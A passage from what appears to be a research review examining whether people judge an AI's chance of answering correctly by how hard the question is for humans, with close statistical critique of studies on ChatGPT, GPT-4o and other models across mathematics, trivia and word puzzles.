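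The failure result for ChatGPT is therefore more informative, but also the least certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.14, and the estimate falls to 0.067 when the researchers control for the participant's initial prediction. In the ChatGPT group, more participants answered a comprehension question incorrectly after seeing a failure than after seeing a success, and the researchers replaced them. If those who misunderstood after seeing ChatGPT fail an easy question differed from those who misunderstood after seeing it fail a hard one, replacing them could have biased the comparison.

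Participants in the ChatGPT group also saw a screenshot of its full reply, because some of its mistakes were hard to believe. Seeing absurd working on a simple sum might lower a person's expectations more than seeing only the word "incorrect". Dreyfuss and Raux think the screenshots had little effect, since participants who saw them spent a median of 35 seconds on the page, compared with 37 seconds in the other group, who saw no screenshot.

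Asking people to predict success on an easy question after seeing a result on another question would have helped to separate general ability from similarity. Raux explains in the pre-registration that the experiment left this out to use fewer participants and because expectations of ChatGPT on easy questions already averaged more than 90%, so they had little room to rise.

### How well the predictions matched ChatGPT's answers

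Dreyfuss and Raux also measured how well the predictions tracked actual results. If participants had been perfectly calibrated, a prediction ten percentage points higher would have meant a ten-point higher chance of a correct answer. The actual increase was 5.8 points for people and only 0.6 points for ChatGPT. Predictions explained 39% of the variation in people's results but only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's.

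The gap between 39% and 0.2% overstates the difference between predictions about people and predictions about ChatGPT. For people, the researchers compared each prediction with the share of test-takers who got the question right, which averages out individual luck. For ChatGPT, they compared it with a single right or wrong answer. The 39% would have been lower if they had used one random person's answer to each question. For example, if success rates averaged 70% and varied between questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, the figure would have been about 12%, still far more than 0.2%.

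Even the weak link between predictions and ChatGPT's answers may not reflect any knowledge of ChatGPT. Participants gave lower predictions for harder questions, and ChatGPT seems to have done very slightly worse on them, so human difficulty alone would produce some agreement. Human difficulty explains roughly 18% of the variation in predictions after removing differences between participants, and ChatGPT's accuracy fell 0.19 to 0.31 times as steeply with difficulty as participants predicted. Multiplying these figures gives an estimate of 0.03 to 0.06 for the coefficient that human difficulty alone would produce. The observed coefficient was 0.06 (the 0.6 points per ten above).

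This calculation is rough, partly because participants saw a larger share of hard questions than the full set of 414 contains. But it suggests that how hard the questions are for humans could account for at least half of participants' small success in predicting ChatGPT's performance, and perhaps all of it. Participants showed little sign of knowing anything else about which questions ChatGPT would fail.

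### Why a flatter slope need not mean weaker projection

The slope for ChatGPT was about half the slope for people. The slope depends both on how strongly people project human difficulty onto AI (λ in the theory) and on how able they think the AI is. Someone who expects ChatGPT to get nearly everything right can't lower their prediction very far, even for questions they think are much harder for it. The difference in slopes therefore doesn't establish that λ is about 0.5, which would mean that people project human difficulty onto AI about half as strongly as they apply it to each other.

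Under the logistic formula for the chance of success, θ − δ, ability minus difficulty, equals ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted chance of success. Predictions about people fell from 85% to 30%, a drop of 2.58 on this scale, and predictions about ChatGPT fell from 90% to 65%, a drop of 1.58. If participants were sure of ChatGPT's ability, and if all the questions were equally hard for it, λ would be 1.58/2.58, or about 0.6.

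Uncertainty about ChatGPT's ability can flatten the slope further. Suppose a participant projects human difficulty fully (λ = 1) but thinks there is a 56% chance that ChatGPT never makes a mistake in school mathematics. Otherwise, they think it is a little worse than an ordinary person and would get 77% of the easiest questions and 21% of the hardest ones right. They would then predict a 90% chance of success on an easy question (0.56 + 0.44 × 0.77) and 65% on a hard one (0.56 + 0.44 × 0.21). These are the averages that Dreyfuss and Raux observed, so the slopes alone can't distinguish a λ of 0.6 from a λ of 1.

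Participants gave exactly 100% in 43% of predictions about ChatGPT, compared with 14% of those about people. Only 3% of participants in the ChatGPT group gave 100% for every question, so most of them did distinguish between at least some questions. But a participant who enters 100% for both a very easy question and a moderately easy one may still think the second is slightly riskier, and the small penalty for rounding up gave participants little reason to report the difference.

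Dreyfuss and Raux examined this by comparing the 10% of participants who were most optimistic about people with everyone who made predictions about ChatGPT. The slopes were nearly the same, at −0.35 (standard error 0.03) for the optimists and −0.32 (0.01) for the ChatGPT group. They conclude that different beliefs about ability explain part of the gap between the original slopes.

This comparison uses 245 predictions from about 22 people, and the way the researchers chose those people affects the result. Anyone with a very high average prediction must have given high predictions for hard questions too, so selecting for high averages also selects for flat slopes. The researchers also matched participants by their predictions on the hardest fifth of questions, which has a similar problem. The slopes were most alike among participants with very high or very low expectations. Both comparisons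 show that high expectations can produce a flat slope even when people are predicting other people, but they don't show that λ is the same for ChatGPT as for a person. A better test would tell both groups the same overall success rate before they made predictions.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) measured a related kind of projection. Participants predicted the choices that a generative AI or other people would make in a series of decision problems, and the researchers estimated how strongly participants projected their own choices onto each. Depending on the problem, projection onto the AI was between 0.63 and 1.24 times as strong as projection onto people, and in most problems it was weaker. The researchers consider the two similar in size. This makes it more plausible that people rely on human difficulty nearly as much when they predict AI success as when they predict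 human success, although people may project difficulty differently from choices.

### What one subject and one old model can establish

A single case is enough to show that people can rely on human difficulty when it barely predicts an AI's results, but not how often this misleads them. That depends on the system, and Bard's results show that it could differ even between two chatbots released within months of each other.

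Mathematics may also encourage people to think about human difficulty. School questions come in a familiar order from easy to hard, and participants had just tried to solve each one. People often ask a chatbot to do a sum without trying it first, so difficulty may have less influence on their expectations. The experiment had no group that made predictions without solving the questions, so the size of the effect of solving them first is unknown.

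However, the researchers measured human difficulty but did not ask participants how hard each question seemed to them, so the slope may understate how much people rely on their own sense of difficulty. This could also help explain why predictions about people had a slope of −0.67 when the true slope was −1.

Only 24% of participants who completed the second part for ChatGPT had ever interacted with an AI, so most can't have learned from their own use that AI fails on questions people find hard, and more likely assumed it. But people who have since used chatbots for several years may know better what is hard for an AI, and might rely less on human difficulty.

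No one appears to have published a direct replication with a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest later experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), measured how much people use an AI after seeing its errors, not how they predict its success on each question. It cites earlier work in which Papenmeier and colleagues found that people thought a predictive model was less accurate when it made errors on tasks labelled "easy" than on tasks labelled "difficult" or "impossible". This result supports the finding about failures, though it comes from a different kind of system.

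Repeating the prediction experiment with a stronger model would require harder questions. In 2023, GPT-4 got about 95% of the 414 TIMSS questions right, so it failed only about 20. With so few failures, researchers could still measure whether people predict less success on questions that humans find harder, but they would struggle to tell whether the model actually fails more often on those questions.

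## Studies of how people generalise from an AI's answers and from their own performance

The mathematics experiment covered one school subject, whereas Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people revise their expectations across 79 tasks, ranging from chemistry and law to logic puzzles. They call the rule people follow the *human generalization function*, which maps a question, an AI's answer to it and a second question to the person's belief that the AI will answer the second question correctly. Other researchers have studied what people infer about an AI from people's own test scores and choices.

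### What one answer changes

Vafa and colleagues took 16,347 questions from two language model tests, MMLU, which is mostly exam-style factual questions, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks designed to be difficult for models. Respondents first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Each respondent judged 15 such pairs of questions, and the survey didn't name the model. For example, someone who goes from 70% to 55% on a metabolism question after seeing a wrong answer in chemistry has a belief change of −15 points.

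In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most respondents didn't change their estimate. The two questions in many pairs had little in common. Seeing a model answer a question about a television sitcom, for example, gives people little reason to revise their view of its arithmetic. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see ability in mathematics as closely related to ability in physics but not to ability in literature. On this view, people assume the same level of ability within a field or group of related fields, but not across all 79 tasks.

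A single answer may also be too little evidence to change an estimate, even within one field. In the earlier worked example, success on an easy task only raised the predicted chance of success on another task from 69% to 70%. A respondent who thinks in round numbers would report 70% both times, so an unchanged estimate doesn't prove that they consider the questions unrelated.

Because random pairs produced so few changes, Vafa and colleagues ran the survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its ranking. This produced 18,480 judgements. For a final test set of 492 pairs, they collected at least eight responses per pair and used the majority response, which counts as one judgement in the published total of 18,972. Since the researchers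 looked for pairs that change beliefs, the dataset can't show how often a single answer does so in everyday use.

### How well the text of the questions predicts belief changes

Vafa and colleagues then tested how well various models could predict whether a pair of questions would change people's beliefs. They measured this with the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen pair that changed beliefs above a randomly chosen pair that didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

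Predictions based only on whether the first answer was correct had an AUC of 0.60. Adding whether both questions came from the same task raised it to 0.69. BERT, which also had the text of the questions, did best with 0.81. GPT-4 scored 0.64, but its prompt contained only ten examples, while the researchers had trained BERT on all 18,480 judgements.

The figure of 0.81 would probably be lower for ordinary pairs, which are harder to tell apart than the extremes used in the test. Two-thirds of the test pairs came from the top 1% of BERT's ranking and one-third from the bottom 1%. Yet only 43% of all test pairs changed the majority's belief, so at least a third of those from the top 1% did not.

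The result shows that people revise their expectations in fairly regular ways, but it is unclear how much of that regularity comes from perceived difficulty, because the text of a question reveals both its topic and how hard it looks.

### The asymmetry between easy and hard questions

To see what BERT had learned, Vafa and colleagues applied it to 10,000 random pairs of questions, once as if the AI had answered the first question correctly and once as if it had answered incorrectly. The average predicted probability of a belief change was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Both figures are probably too high for random pairs, since BERT's training data contained many pairs chosen to change beliefs. But in the survey responses, beliefs also changed more often after wrong answers.

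One of their examples pairs a basic question about colour with a complex one about chemistry. BERT predicted that a correct answer about colour would be unlikely to change people's beliefs about the chemistry question, and that a wrong answer would be more likely to. Vafa and colleagues suggest that people may be judging how difficult each question is. A correct answer to an easy question is little evidence that an AI can answer a hard one, but an AI that fails the easy question seems unlikely to manage the hard one.

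They offer this as a qualitative reading and stress that it doesn't always hold. They did not measure human difficulty for any of the questions, so they can't say how strongly it affects people's beliefs. Some respondents explained their answers. One wrote, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". Another wrote, "This question is just math, it should know", a judgement about what computers are good at rather than what people find hard.

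The higher figure for wrong answers could also mean that people give more weight to failures of any kind. The ability model in Dreyfuss and Raux's theory more specifically predicts that the pattern should reverse for hard questions. In the worked example, success on a hard task changed the prediction by 12 points and failure changed it by 5. Vafa and colleagues have released their survey data, so researchers could test for this reversal by measuring how difficult people find the survey questions.

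A small additional experiment used high-school chemistry questions and simple logic puzzles to compare how people generalise from an AI's answers and from a person's. Respondents knew that some answers came from AI systems and others from people, but not which, so they had to treat both in much the same way. Their confidence matched actual results better when the answers came from people. This resembles the earlier example in which one rule scored 80% on System A and 50% on System B.

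However, only 15 people supplied the human answers, and the experiment didn't measure each question's difficulty. The AI systems may have failed on different questions than people did, or an AI system's success on one question may have been less informative about its success on another.

### Why GPT-4 ranked both first and last

Vafa and colleagues also asked whether people's expectations would lead them to use an AI where it works. They scored each question using *b*, the estimated belief that the AI would succeed. A question earns *b* points if the AI gets it right and *α*(1 − *b*) points if it gets it wrong, where *α* is the weight given to wrong answers. They divided the total by the maximum possible score.

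A user for whom mistakes are *α* times as important as correct answers should use the AI only when its chance of success is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). This threshold is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99.

Vafa and colleagues compared eight models, the newest from the GPT-4 generation. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored highest at 0.569, while the others scored between 0.466 and 0.528. At the 99% threshold, it scored lowest at 0.379, while the others scored between 0.381 and 0.392. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

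This probably happened because, with *α* at 99 in the formula, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the AI on the questions it gets wrong. A score of about 0.38 means that they gave it, on average, a little over a 60% chance of success on those questions. A more accurate AI gives people more correct answers to generalise from, which raises their expectations even for the questions it will fail. This can happen whether or not people consider how hard the questions are for humans.

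The differences at 99% are also very small. The researchers sampled 500 pairs of questions, gave no margins of error and estimated people's beliefs with BERT instead of surveying people about each model. The ranking is best read as a historical example of how a more accurate AI can mislead people, not as a guide to current systems.

### Estimating an AI's score from one's own

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* examined how people's views of their own performance affect their expectations of an AI. In January 2023, the researchers had 203 online workers each answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated how many questions they and a partner had each answered correctly. The partner was either an AI or a person who had taken the test earlier. The researchers matched the AI and human partners in accuracy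 on each topic. Two-thirds of the participants then saw both actual scores, and the rest received no feedback.

Without feedback, participants estimated on average that an AI partner had scored 3.0 questions higher than they had themselves, compared with 0.8 for a human partner. Feedback narrowed this difference, but after 16 sets participants still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

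Participants also generalised across topics. Those with less accurate AI partners lowered their estimates by similar amounts on all four topics after the first round, even though they had been underestimating the AI in mathematics and video games. But in Vafa and colleagues' survey, seeing a single answer usually did not change people's predictions. This may be because a score out of 12 is much stronger evidence than one answer.

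The researchers then compared three statistical models of how participants arrived at their estimates. All three are versions of item response theory, in which a score depends on ability minus difficulty, much like the formula in Dreyfuss and Raux's theory. Difficulty is measured here for a whole set of 12 questions, not for each question. The simplest model assumes that participants think the partner has the same ability as they do and finds the same sets hard. Another allows the partner's ability to differ on each topic but keeps the difficulties the same. The most flexible model estimates both the partner's ability and the difficulties independently of how participants see themselves.

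The researchers fitted each model to a participant's earlier rounds and used it to predict that participant's estimates in the next round. The table gives the average log probability that each model assigned to the participant's actual estimate. Values closer to zero are better, and random guessing among the 13 possible scores gives −2.56.

| Assumed view of the partner | Human partner, feedback | AI partner, feedback | Human partner, no feedback | AI partner, no feedback |
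|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ability, same difficulties | −2.69 | −3.36 | −2.68 | −5.80 |
| Different ability, same difficulties | −2.00 | −2.18 | −1.89 | −1.72 |
| Different ability, independent difficulties | −2.13 | −2.13 | −2.07 | −1.77 |

With feedback, the model with shared difficulties fitted best for human partners, and the model with independent difficulties fitted best for AI partners. The researchers conclude that people's views of themselves matter less when they judge an AI than when they judge another person. But the difference in fit is small for AI partners. The model with independent difficulties gave participants' actual estimates only about 5% more probability per set, whereas for human partners the model with shared difficulties gave them about 14% more.

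### Whether this conflicts with strong projection

If people judge an AI by how hard questions are for humans, one might expect the model with shared difficulties to fit best for AI partners too. It did for participants who received no feedback (−1.72 against −1.77). These participants are also the better comparison with the mathematics experiment, where participants made their first predictions without seeing any of ChatGPT's results on the questions. Participants who received feedback may have learned that the AI's scores didn't follow their own, or may simply have relied on its past scores.

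The researchers assigned feedback at random, so its effect can be tested with their data. But only about 34 people judged an AI without feedback, and the researchers give no margins of error for these figures. The two models differ by 0.05 in each AI column, which could easily be chance. Two other measures of fit, which combine participants with and without feedback, favour independent difficulties for AI partners. Feedback is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation.

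Participants in the mathematics experiment judged single questions, while those in the trivia study judged sets of 12. Averaging over a set hides most of the variation in difficulty between questions. Suppose the human difficulty of trivia questions has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and each set is a random sample of 12. The average difficulty of a set then has a standard deviation of 25/√12, or about 7 points.

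In the mathematics experiment, each extra point of human difficulty lowered predictions by 0.32 points for ChatGPT and about twice that for a person. At those rates, a set 7 points harder would lower the estimated score by about a quarter of a question for an AI partner and just over half a question for a human partner. Participants could answer only in whole numbers, so even strong projection onto the AI could be hard to detect. The trivia study can't test this explanation because it collected no predictions about single questions.

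Each participant saw each set only once, so the model with independent difficulties had no earlier estimate from which to learn how hard that participant thought the set was for the AI. In effect, it predicted the participant's usual estimate for the topic. It fit slightly better than the model with shared difficulties because, when participants got feedback, their own sense of a set's difficulty didn't help to predict their estimates for the AI. The better fit therefore doesn't mean that participants had their own idea of which sets were hard for the AI.

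Without feedback, participants who thought they had done badly on a set also lowered their estimates for a human partner, while their estimates for an AI partner changed much less. As in the mathematics experiment, high expectations of the AI could explain the smaller change even if participants thought both partners found the same sets hard. Suppose a participant expects to get 60% of an easier set right and 40% of a harder one. With ability gaps close to those the researchers estimated for the more accurate partners, the participant's expectations would fall 17 points for a human partner, from 77% to 60%, but only 11 points for an AI, from 89% to 78%.

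High expectations of the partner can't fully explain why the model with independent difficulties fitted better when participants received feedback, because the model with shared difficulties also allows for a more able partner. But the two models are harder to tell apart when participants' estimates change less.

A person's own score is also different from how hard a set is for people in general. Someone who knows nothing about art may do badly on an easy art history set and still realise that most people would do well on it. If they expect an AI to find the same sets easy or hard as most people do, they will predict a high score for it despite their own low one. The mathematics experiment compared predictions with difficulty for people in general, but the statistical models in the trivia study start from each set's measured difficulty and adjust it to fit the participant's self-assessments.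 This combines difficulty for people in general with difficulty for the participant, so the results can't show which of them participants used.

### Projecting human choices onto an AI

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* distinguishes between people in general and the individual participant, but it is about choices rather than correct answers. In January 2025, 300 participants made nine decisions involving risk, patience, generosity and strategy. They then predicted the average choice GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, would make on behalf of a user. Predictions within 10% of the correct figure earned a bonus.

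The researchers measured projection with an index that compares the average prediction (*P*) with the average human choice (*X*) and the average AI choice (*Y*):

index = 1 − |*P* − *Y*| / (|*P* − *Y*| + |*P* − *X*|).

The index shows where the average prediction falls between the human choice (0) and the AI's (1). In one decision, participants could give away some of their 100 tokens, and the recipient would get two for each one given. People gave 28.9 tokens on average and GPT-4o gave 64.0, but participants predicted that it would give 32.6, which gives an index of about 0.1. Across the nine decisions, the index ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the average prediction was always much closer to the human choice than to GPT-4o's.

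The average prediction was between the human and AI choices in eight of the nine decisions. The exception was a bet with a 35% chance of winning, on which people wagered 32.0 tokens and GPT-4o wagered 11.8. Participants predicted 36.5, which is further from the AI's choice than the human average. The index for this bet is still 0.15, because the formula ignores the direction of the distances. A low index therefore shows that predictions were close to human choices, but it does not show that participants had partly recognised how the AI differs.

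Participants also projected their own choices onto the AI. In the decision with doubled tokens, participants who gave ten tokens more than others predicted, on average, that GPT-4o would give about five more. Those who had been more generous in similar decisions also expected GPT-4o to give away more when it had 200 tokens. They hadn't faced that decision themselves, so they weren't simply repeating remembered answers. Their choices about risk were much less useful for predicting this expectation.

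The researchers found that participants projected both the average human choice and their own choice onto the AI, and that these were separate tendencies. If the same is true of difficulty, comparing people's estimates for an AI with their own scores would capture only part of their projection. There was no clear evidence that more frequent AI users projected their own choices less, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest reduction.

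These results don't show how people predict an AI's success, because most of the decisions had no correct answer. Giving away 29 tokens is no more correct than giving away 64, and neither choice shows what a person or an AI finds difficult. A user might expect a chatbot to be as generous as they are without expecting it to find long division as hard as they do. The index therefore can't be used to estimate λ, the weight that people give to human difficulty in Dreyfuss and Raux's theory.

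## Comparisons of which questions people and models find hard

Human difficulty predicts an AI's failures only to the extent that people and that AI have trouble with the same questions. In 2023, ChatGPT's failures on school mathematics showed almost no overlap with the questions people found hard, but this is weak evidence about other models and subjects. Other researchers have compared people and models on exams, quizzes and word puzzles. On text questions, models usually fail more often when people find the question harder, though the correlations are moderate. On visual puzzles, the models tested so far have scored too close to chance to show much of a pattern.

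### How overlap sets the size of the confound

Suppose a participant knows nothing about an AI and predicts its failures entirely from how hard each question seems. If perceived difficulty is related to the AI's failures only through human difficulty, then

correlation of predictions with model difficulty = correlation of perceived with human difficulty × difficulty overlap.

If perceived and human difficulty correlate at 0.7 and the overlap is 0.4, this participant's predictions correlate with model difficulty at 0.28. A researcher who doesn't know the overlap could easily mistake that correlation for modest knowledge of the AI. If the overlap were 0.1, the same participant's correlation would be only 0.07.

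### Failure rates, ratings, disagreement and time

Measuring human difficulty requires many people to attempt every item. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) uses data from the New York Times Spelling Bee, a daily puzzle in which players make words from seven letters. The data include results from 10,000 solvers per puzzle, although some solvers may have used the site's hints. Other studies use the term "difficulty" for different measures.

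Difficulty ratings can substitute for measurements of how often people fail a question. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, tested 30 freely downloadable models on 8,640 French quiz questions, which a quiz website had labelled "beginner", "confirmed" or "expert". Average accuracy fell from 60% on beginner questions to 52% on confirmed ones and 48% on expert ones. The labels reflect what quiz writers consider hard, and people may not fail the higher-rated questions more often, since a writer who knows a subject well can misjudge what others know.

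Disagreement between human markers is a less direct sign of difficulty than failure. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models marked children's short written answers. Success was measured by agreement with human marks, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Hardy treated low agreement among the human markers as a sign that an item was hard for experts to mark, and found that it didn't predict how well models agreed with them (estimated coefficient 0.00, 95% interval −0.27 to 0.28).

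This result is weaker evidence of divergence than it looks. The 890 results cover only ten items, and a simple correlation across ten items must exceed about 0.63 to differ reliably from zero. Markers can also disagree because the marking scheme is vague, as Hardy points out, even if neither finds the marking hard. But inconsistent human marks limit how closely any model can match them, which should have produced some positive relationship. Its absence suggests that something else mattered more, such as the subject. Models agreed less with people on reading questions than on science questions.

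Researchers also measure how long a task takes a person. Longer tasks often have higher failure rates, but typing out a long table can take an hour and almost nobody gets it wrong.

### Text tasks on which models fail more as human difficulty rises

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) call the match between human difficulty and a model's errors *difficulty concordance*. They tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. They estimated human difficulty from features of the items, such as the number of carries in a sum, and from a survey of how hard people expected the items to be. The models were right more often on items that are easy for people, but they made mistakes at every level of difficulty, even the lowest.

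The models in that study are now several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The finding still illustrates that a model can fail some of the easiest questions even when its errors correlate clearly with what people find hard. A user who stops checking easy answers will miss those failures.

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured difficulty by timing skilled people on software and reasoning tasks that took from a few seconds to several hours (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). The models' average success rate fell as human time rose, and the logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation in that rate between tasks. This is the strongest relationship in the literature, but it describes an average over many models. Averaging removes much of what is peculiar to each model,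 so human time would predict a single model's failures less well.

*Human-Aligned Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) has a larger set of ordinary reasoning questions. It contains 9,794 questions from Chinese civil service exams, each with the share of people who answered it correctly on online practice sites. The researchers tested 12 models on the questions and grouped the results by human success rate. The table shows the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall.

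| Type of question | 0–20% of people right | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 43% | 55% | 66% | 74% | 89% |
| Definitions | 38% | 67% | 84% | 89% | 96% |
| Logic | 24% | 62% | 76% | 87% | 95% |
| Visual patterns | 45% | 24% | 28% | 30% | 36% |

On the three kinds of text question, all 12 models were more accurate at each step towards questions that more people get right. This would help a participant who predicted AI success from human difficulty. GPT-4o got 92% of the easiest logic questions right, but 39% of those that 40–60% of people solve. In a test with equal numbers of each, predicting that it would get the easiest questions right and the harder ones wrong would be correct about 76% of the time. On visual questions from the same two difficulty groups, the same rule would be correct 51% of the time.

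The models' wrong answers also resembled people's. When a model made a mistake, it was more likely to choose the most common human wrong answer on hard questions than on easy ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in hard questions are more misleading for people and models alike. If so, a participant who is misled by a wrong option and expects the AI to choose it too will sometimes be right without knowing anything about the AI.

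### Why very high and very low scores hide overlap

The correlation between human and model difficulty can be small because a model fails on different questions from people, or because it rarely fails. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) introduces Dutch puzzles that show the difference. Each puzzle gives three clues to different meanings of one Dutch word. The clues for *advocaat*, for example, describe a football coach, an egg-based drink and a lawyer. Each of the 200 test puzzles received three answers from a pool of nine native speakers, and 54% of these answers were correct. The models answered each puzzle six times, with the clues in a different order each time.

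Van Noord and Voors grouped the puzzles by how many of the three people had solved them and published model accuracy for each group, but no correlations. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those group averages. One is the correlation between the share of people who solved a puzzle and whether a single answer from the model was right. The other is the AUC, which here is the probability that a puzzle the model got wrong had fewer human solvers than one it got right, counting ties as half.

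| Model | All 200 puzzles | 43 puzzles that nobody solved | 57 puzzles that all three solved | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fietje 2 Instruct | 7.0% | 4.3% | 10.5% | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.3% | 21.3% | 55.8% | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.2% | 31.4% | 78.9% | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 72.5% | 95.3% | 0.24 | 0.71 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the comparison, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three people had missed. Van Noord and Voors looked through these puzzles and couldn't find a single reason why. Human difficulty still matters for this model, because those 43 puzzles, about a fifth of the set, produced just over half of its errors. By AUC, human difficulty separates GPT-5.6 Sol's failures from its successes as well as it does GPT-4.1's, though the correlation is a third smaller.

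The correlation shrinks because a model with few failures leaves little variation to explain. Suppose that human difficulty follows a normal distribution, that the model answers each question once, and that it fails exactly the questions that are hardest for people. Even this perfect match gives a correlation of only

φ(*z*)/√(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the share of questions the model fails, *z* is the point on a standard normal curve that cuts off the hardest share *p*, and φ(*z*) is the height of the curve at that point. The maximum is 0.80 for a model that fails half the questions, 0.47 for one that fails 5% and 0.27 for one that fails 1%.

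The effect of relying on human difficulty in a success-prediction test depends on whether participants answer yes or no or give probabilities. A participant who predicts failure on the 43 puzzles nobody solved and success on the other 157 would score 67% with GPT-4.1, compared with 59% for always predicting success. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the same predictions would score 79%, compared with 89%. Relying on human difficulty therefore improves yes-or-no predictions for GPT-4.1 and worsens them for GPT-5.6 Sol. If participants give probabilities and the researcher checks only whether the puzzles the model failed received lower ones, human difficulty helps equally with both models.

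*Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025), a study of Japanese quizzes, has the same limitation. It used 3,968 questions from a quiz app in which players can buzz in before the question is complete. Players got 41.6% right on average, and GPT-4o, which saw each question in full, got 95.0%. Human and model error rates were positively correlated, but the paper gives no coefficient. In half of the study's settings, models made the most errors on questions that only 20–40% of people got wrong. The researchers take this as a sign that some questions are easy for people and hard for models.

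Sugiura and colleagues also showed GPT-4o only the beginning of each question, to imitate a player who buzzes early. With the first quarter of the text, its accuracy fell to 44.2%, close to the human average. This leaves far more failures to analyse, but it changes the task. The researchers cut every question at the same proportion of its length, although some questions reveal the decisive fact early and others only at the end, and the human players had chosen when to buzz.

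Scores near chance cause the opposite problem. On the visual questions in the civil service exams, the 12 models were right only 25–30% of the time overall. Such questions usually have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A model that is guessing does equally well on easy and hard questions. Qiu and colleagues note that the accuracy of some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, didn't fall as questions got harder for people, and conclude that the models lack human-like visual reasoning. But the published percentages imply that the hardest group contains only 22 visual questions, of which Gemini got 10 right. Without that group, its accuracy rises from 24% to 36% as the questions get easier for people. These results show that human difficulty was of little use for predicting how those models would do on visual questions in 2025. It is unknown whether it would help predict the performance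 of a model that can solve most of them.

Mosolova and Seddah compared models with five French speakers on French trivia, using the six topics on which models did best and the six on which they did worst. On the topics that were hard for models, the people's accuracy fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models' accuracy stayed near 25%, the level of guessing, at every difficulty. The researchers conclude that the difficulty scale for models differs from the human one. However, choosing the models' worst topics makes similarly low accuracy at every difficulty likely, and five people are too few to establish how hard the questions are for people in general. The results support a narrower conclusion, that when a model knows nothing about a topic, a question's difficulty doesn't help predict whether the model will answer it correctly.

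### Shared and separate causes of difficulty

Unfamiliarity is one reason why the same questions are hard for people and models. In the Dutch puzzles, both did better when the answer appeared more often in a large collection of newspaper text, with a correlation with success of 0.45 for models and 0.34 for people. Puzzles about subjects with widely read Wikipedia pages were also easier for both. A participant who expects a model to fail because the word is obscure is therefore using a clue that is relevant to models as well.

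Topics familiar to people can also differ from those common in a model's training text. Among the Japanese quiz questions, GPT-4o failed 3.4% of those whose answer had its own Wikipedia article and 12.7% of those whose answer had no entry at all. People did almost equally well on the two groups, with success rates of 41.9% and 40.5%. The questions without an entry made up 11% of the set but about 28% of GPT-4o's errors. Someone who knew this could predict some GPT-4o failures that they could not predict from human difficulty.

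Similarly, in the French quizzes, all 30 models correctly gave the diameter of the golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India, but only four correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss receives from a merchant in *The Hunger Games*. Models did best on history and geography and worst on subjects such as music, films, celebrities and news. Mosolova and Seddah suggest that standard reference sources repeat facts about music, films and the like less often.

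People and models differ in which Spelling Bee words they find hard because of how models produce words. Tuck and Verma tested 39 configurations of Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini on 58 puzzles with 2,710 accepted answers, counting a word once for each puzzle it appeared in. The rank correlation between human difficulty and the models' misses was 0.28–0.30 for most of the Qwen3 models, 0.41 for GPT-5-mini and 0.42 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Tuck and Verma write that human difficulty leaves 60–80% of the variance unexplained, but their squared correlations imply 82–92%.

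Some of the words that models missed are very easy for people. On average, 91% of solvers found "data", but the models missed it 94% of the time. "Papa", "ammo" and "illicit" show the same pattern. Thirty of the 39 configurations were versions of Qwen3, some of them very weak, which pushes up the average miss rate. But even if all thirty missed "data" in all five puzzles that contained it, the other nine must have missed it in at least 33 of their 45 attempts to produce the published 94%.

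Tuck and Verma hypothesise that models rarely generate words with unusual letter patterns unless the context prompts them. The task also asks for as many words as possible, and even GPT-5-mini listed only about two-thirds of the accepted ones. A model that leaves out "data" may therefore have ended its list too soon, and might still recognise the word as valid if asked. Both people and models did better on short words than on long ones, but the difference was larger for models. People's success rate was 1.3 times as high on four-letter words as on words of seven or more letters, while the ratio for models ranged from 1.5 to more than 71.

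### Human difficulty inside models and in their own estimates

A model can contain information about how hard questions are for people even if its own failures follow a different pattern. Lugoloobi and colleagues examined this using about 4,000 problems from American school mathematics competitions, with difficulty scores based on students' results. They used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a question. Before the model began to answer, one probe estimated how hard the problem was for students, and another estimated how often the model would solve it.

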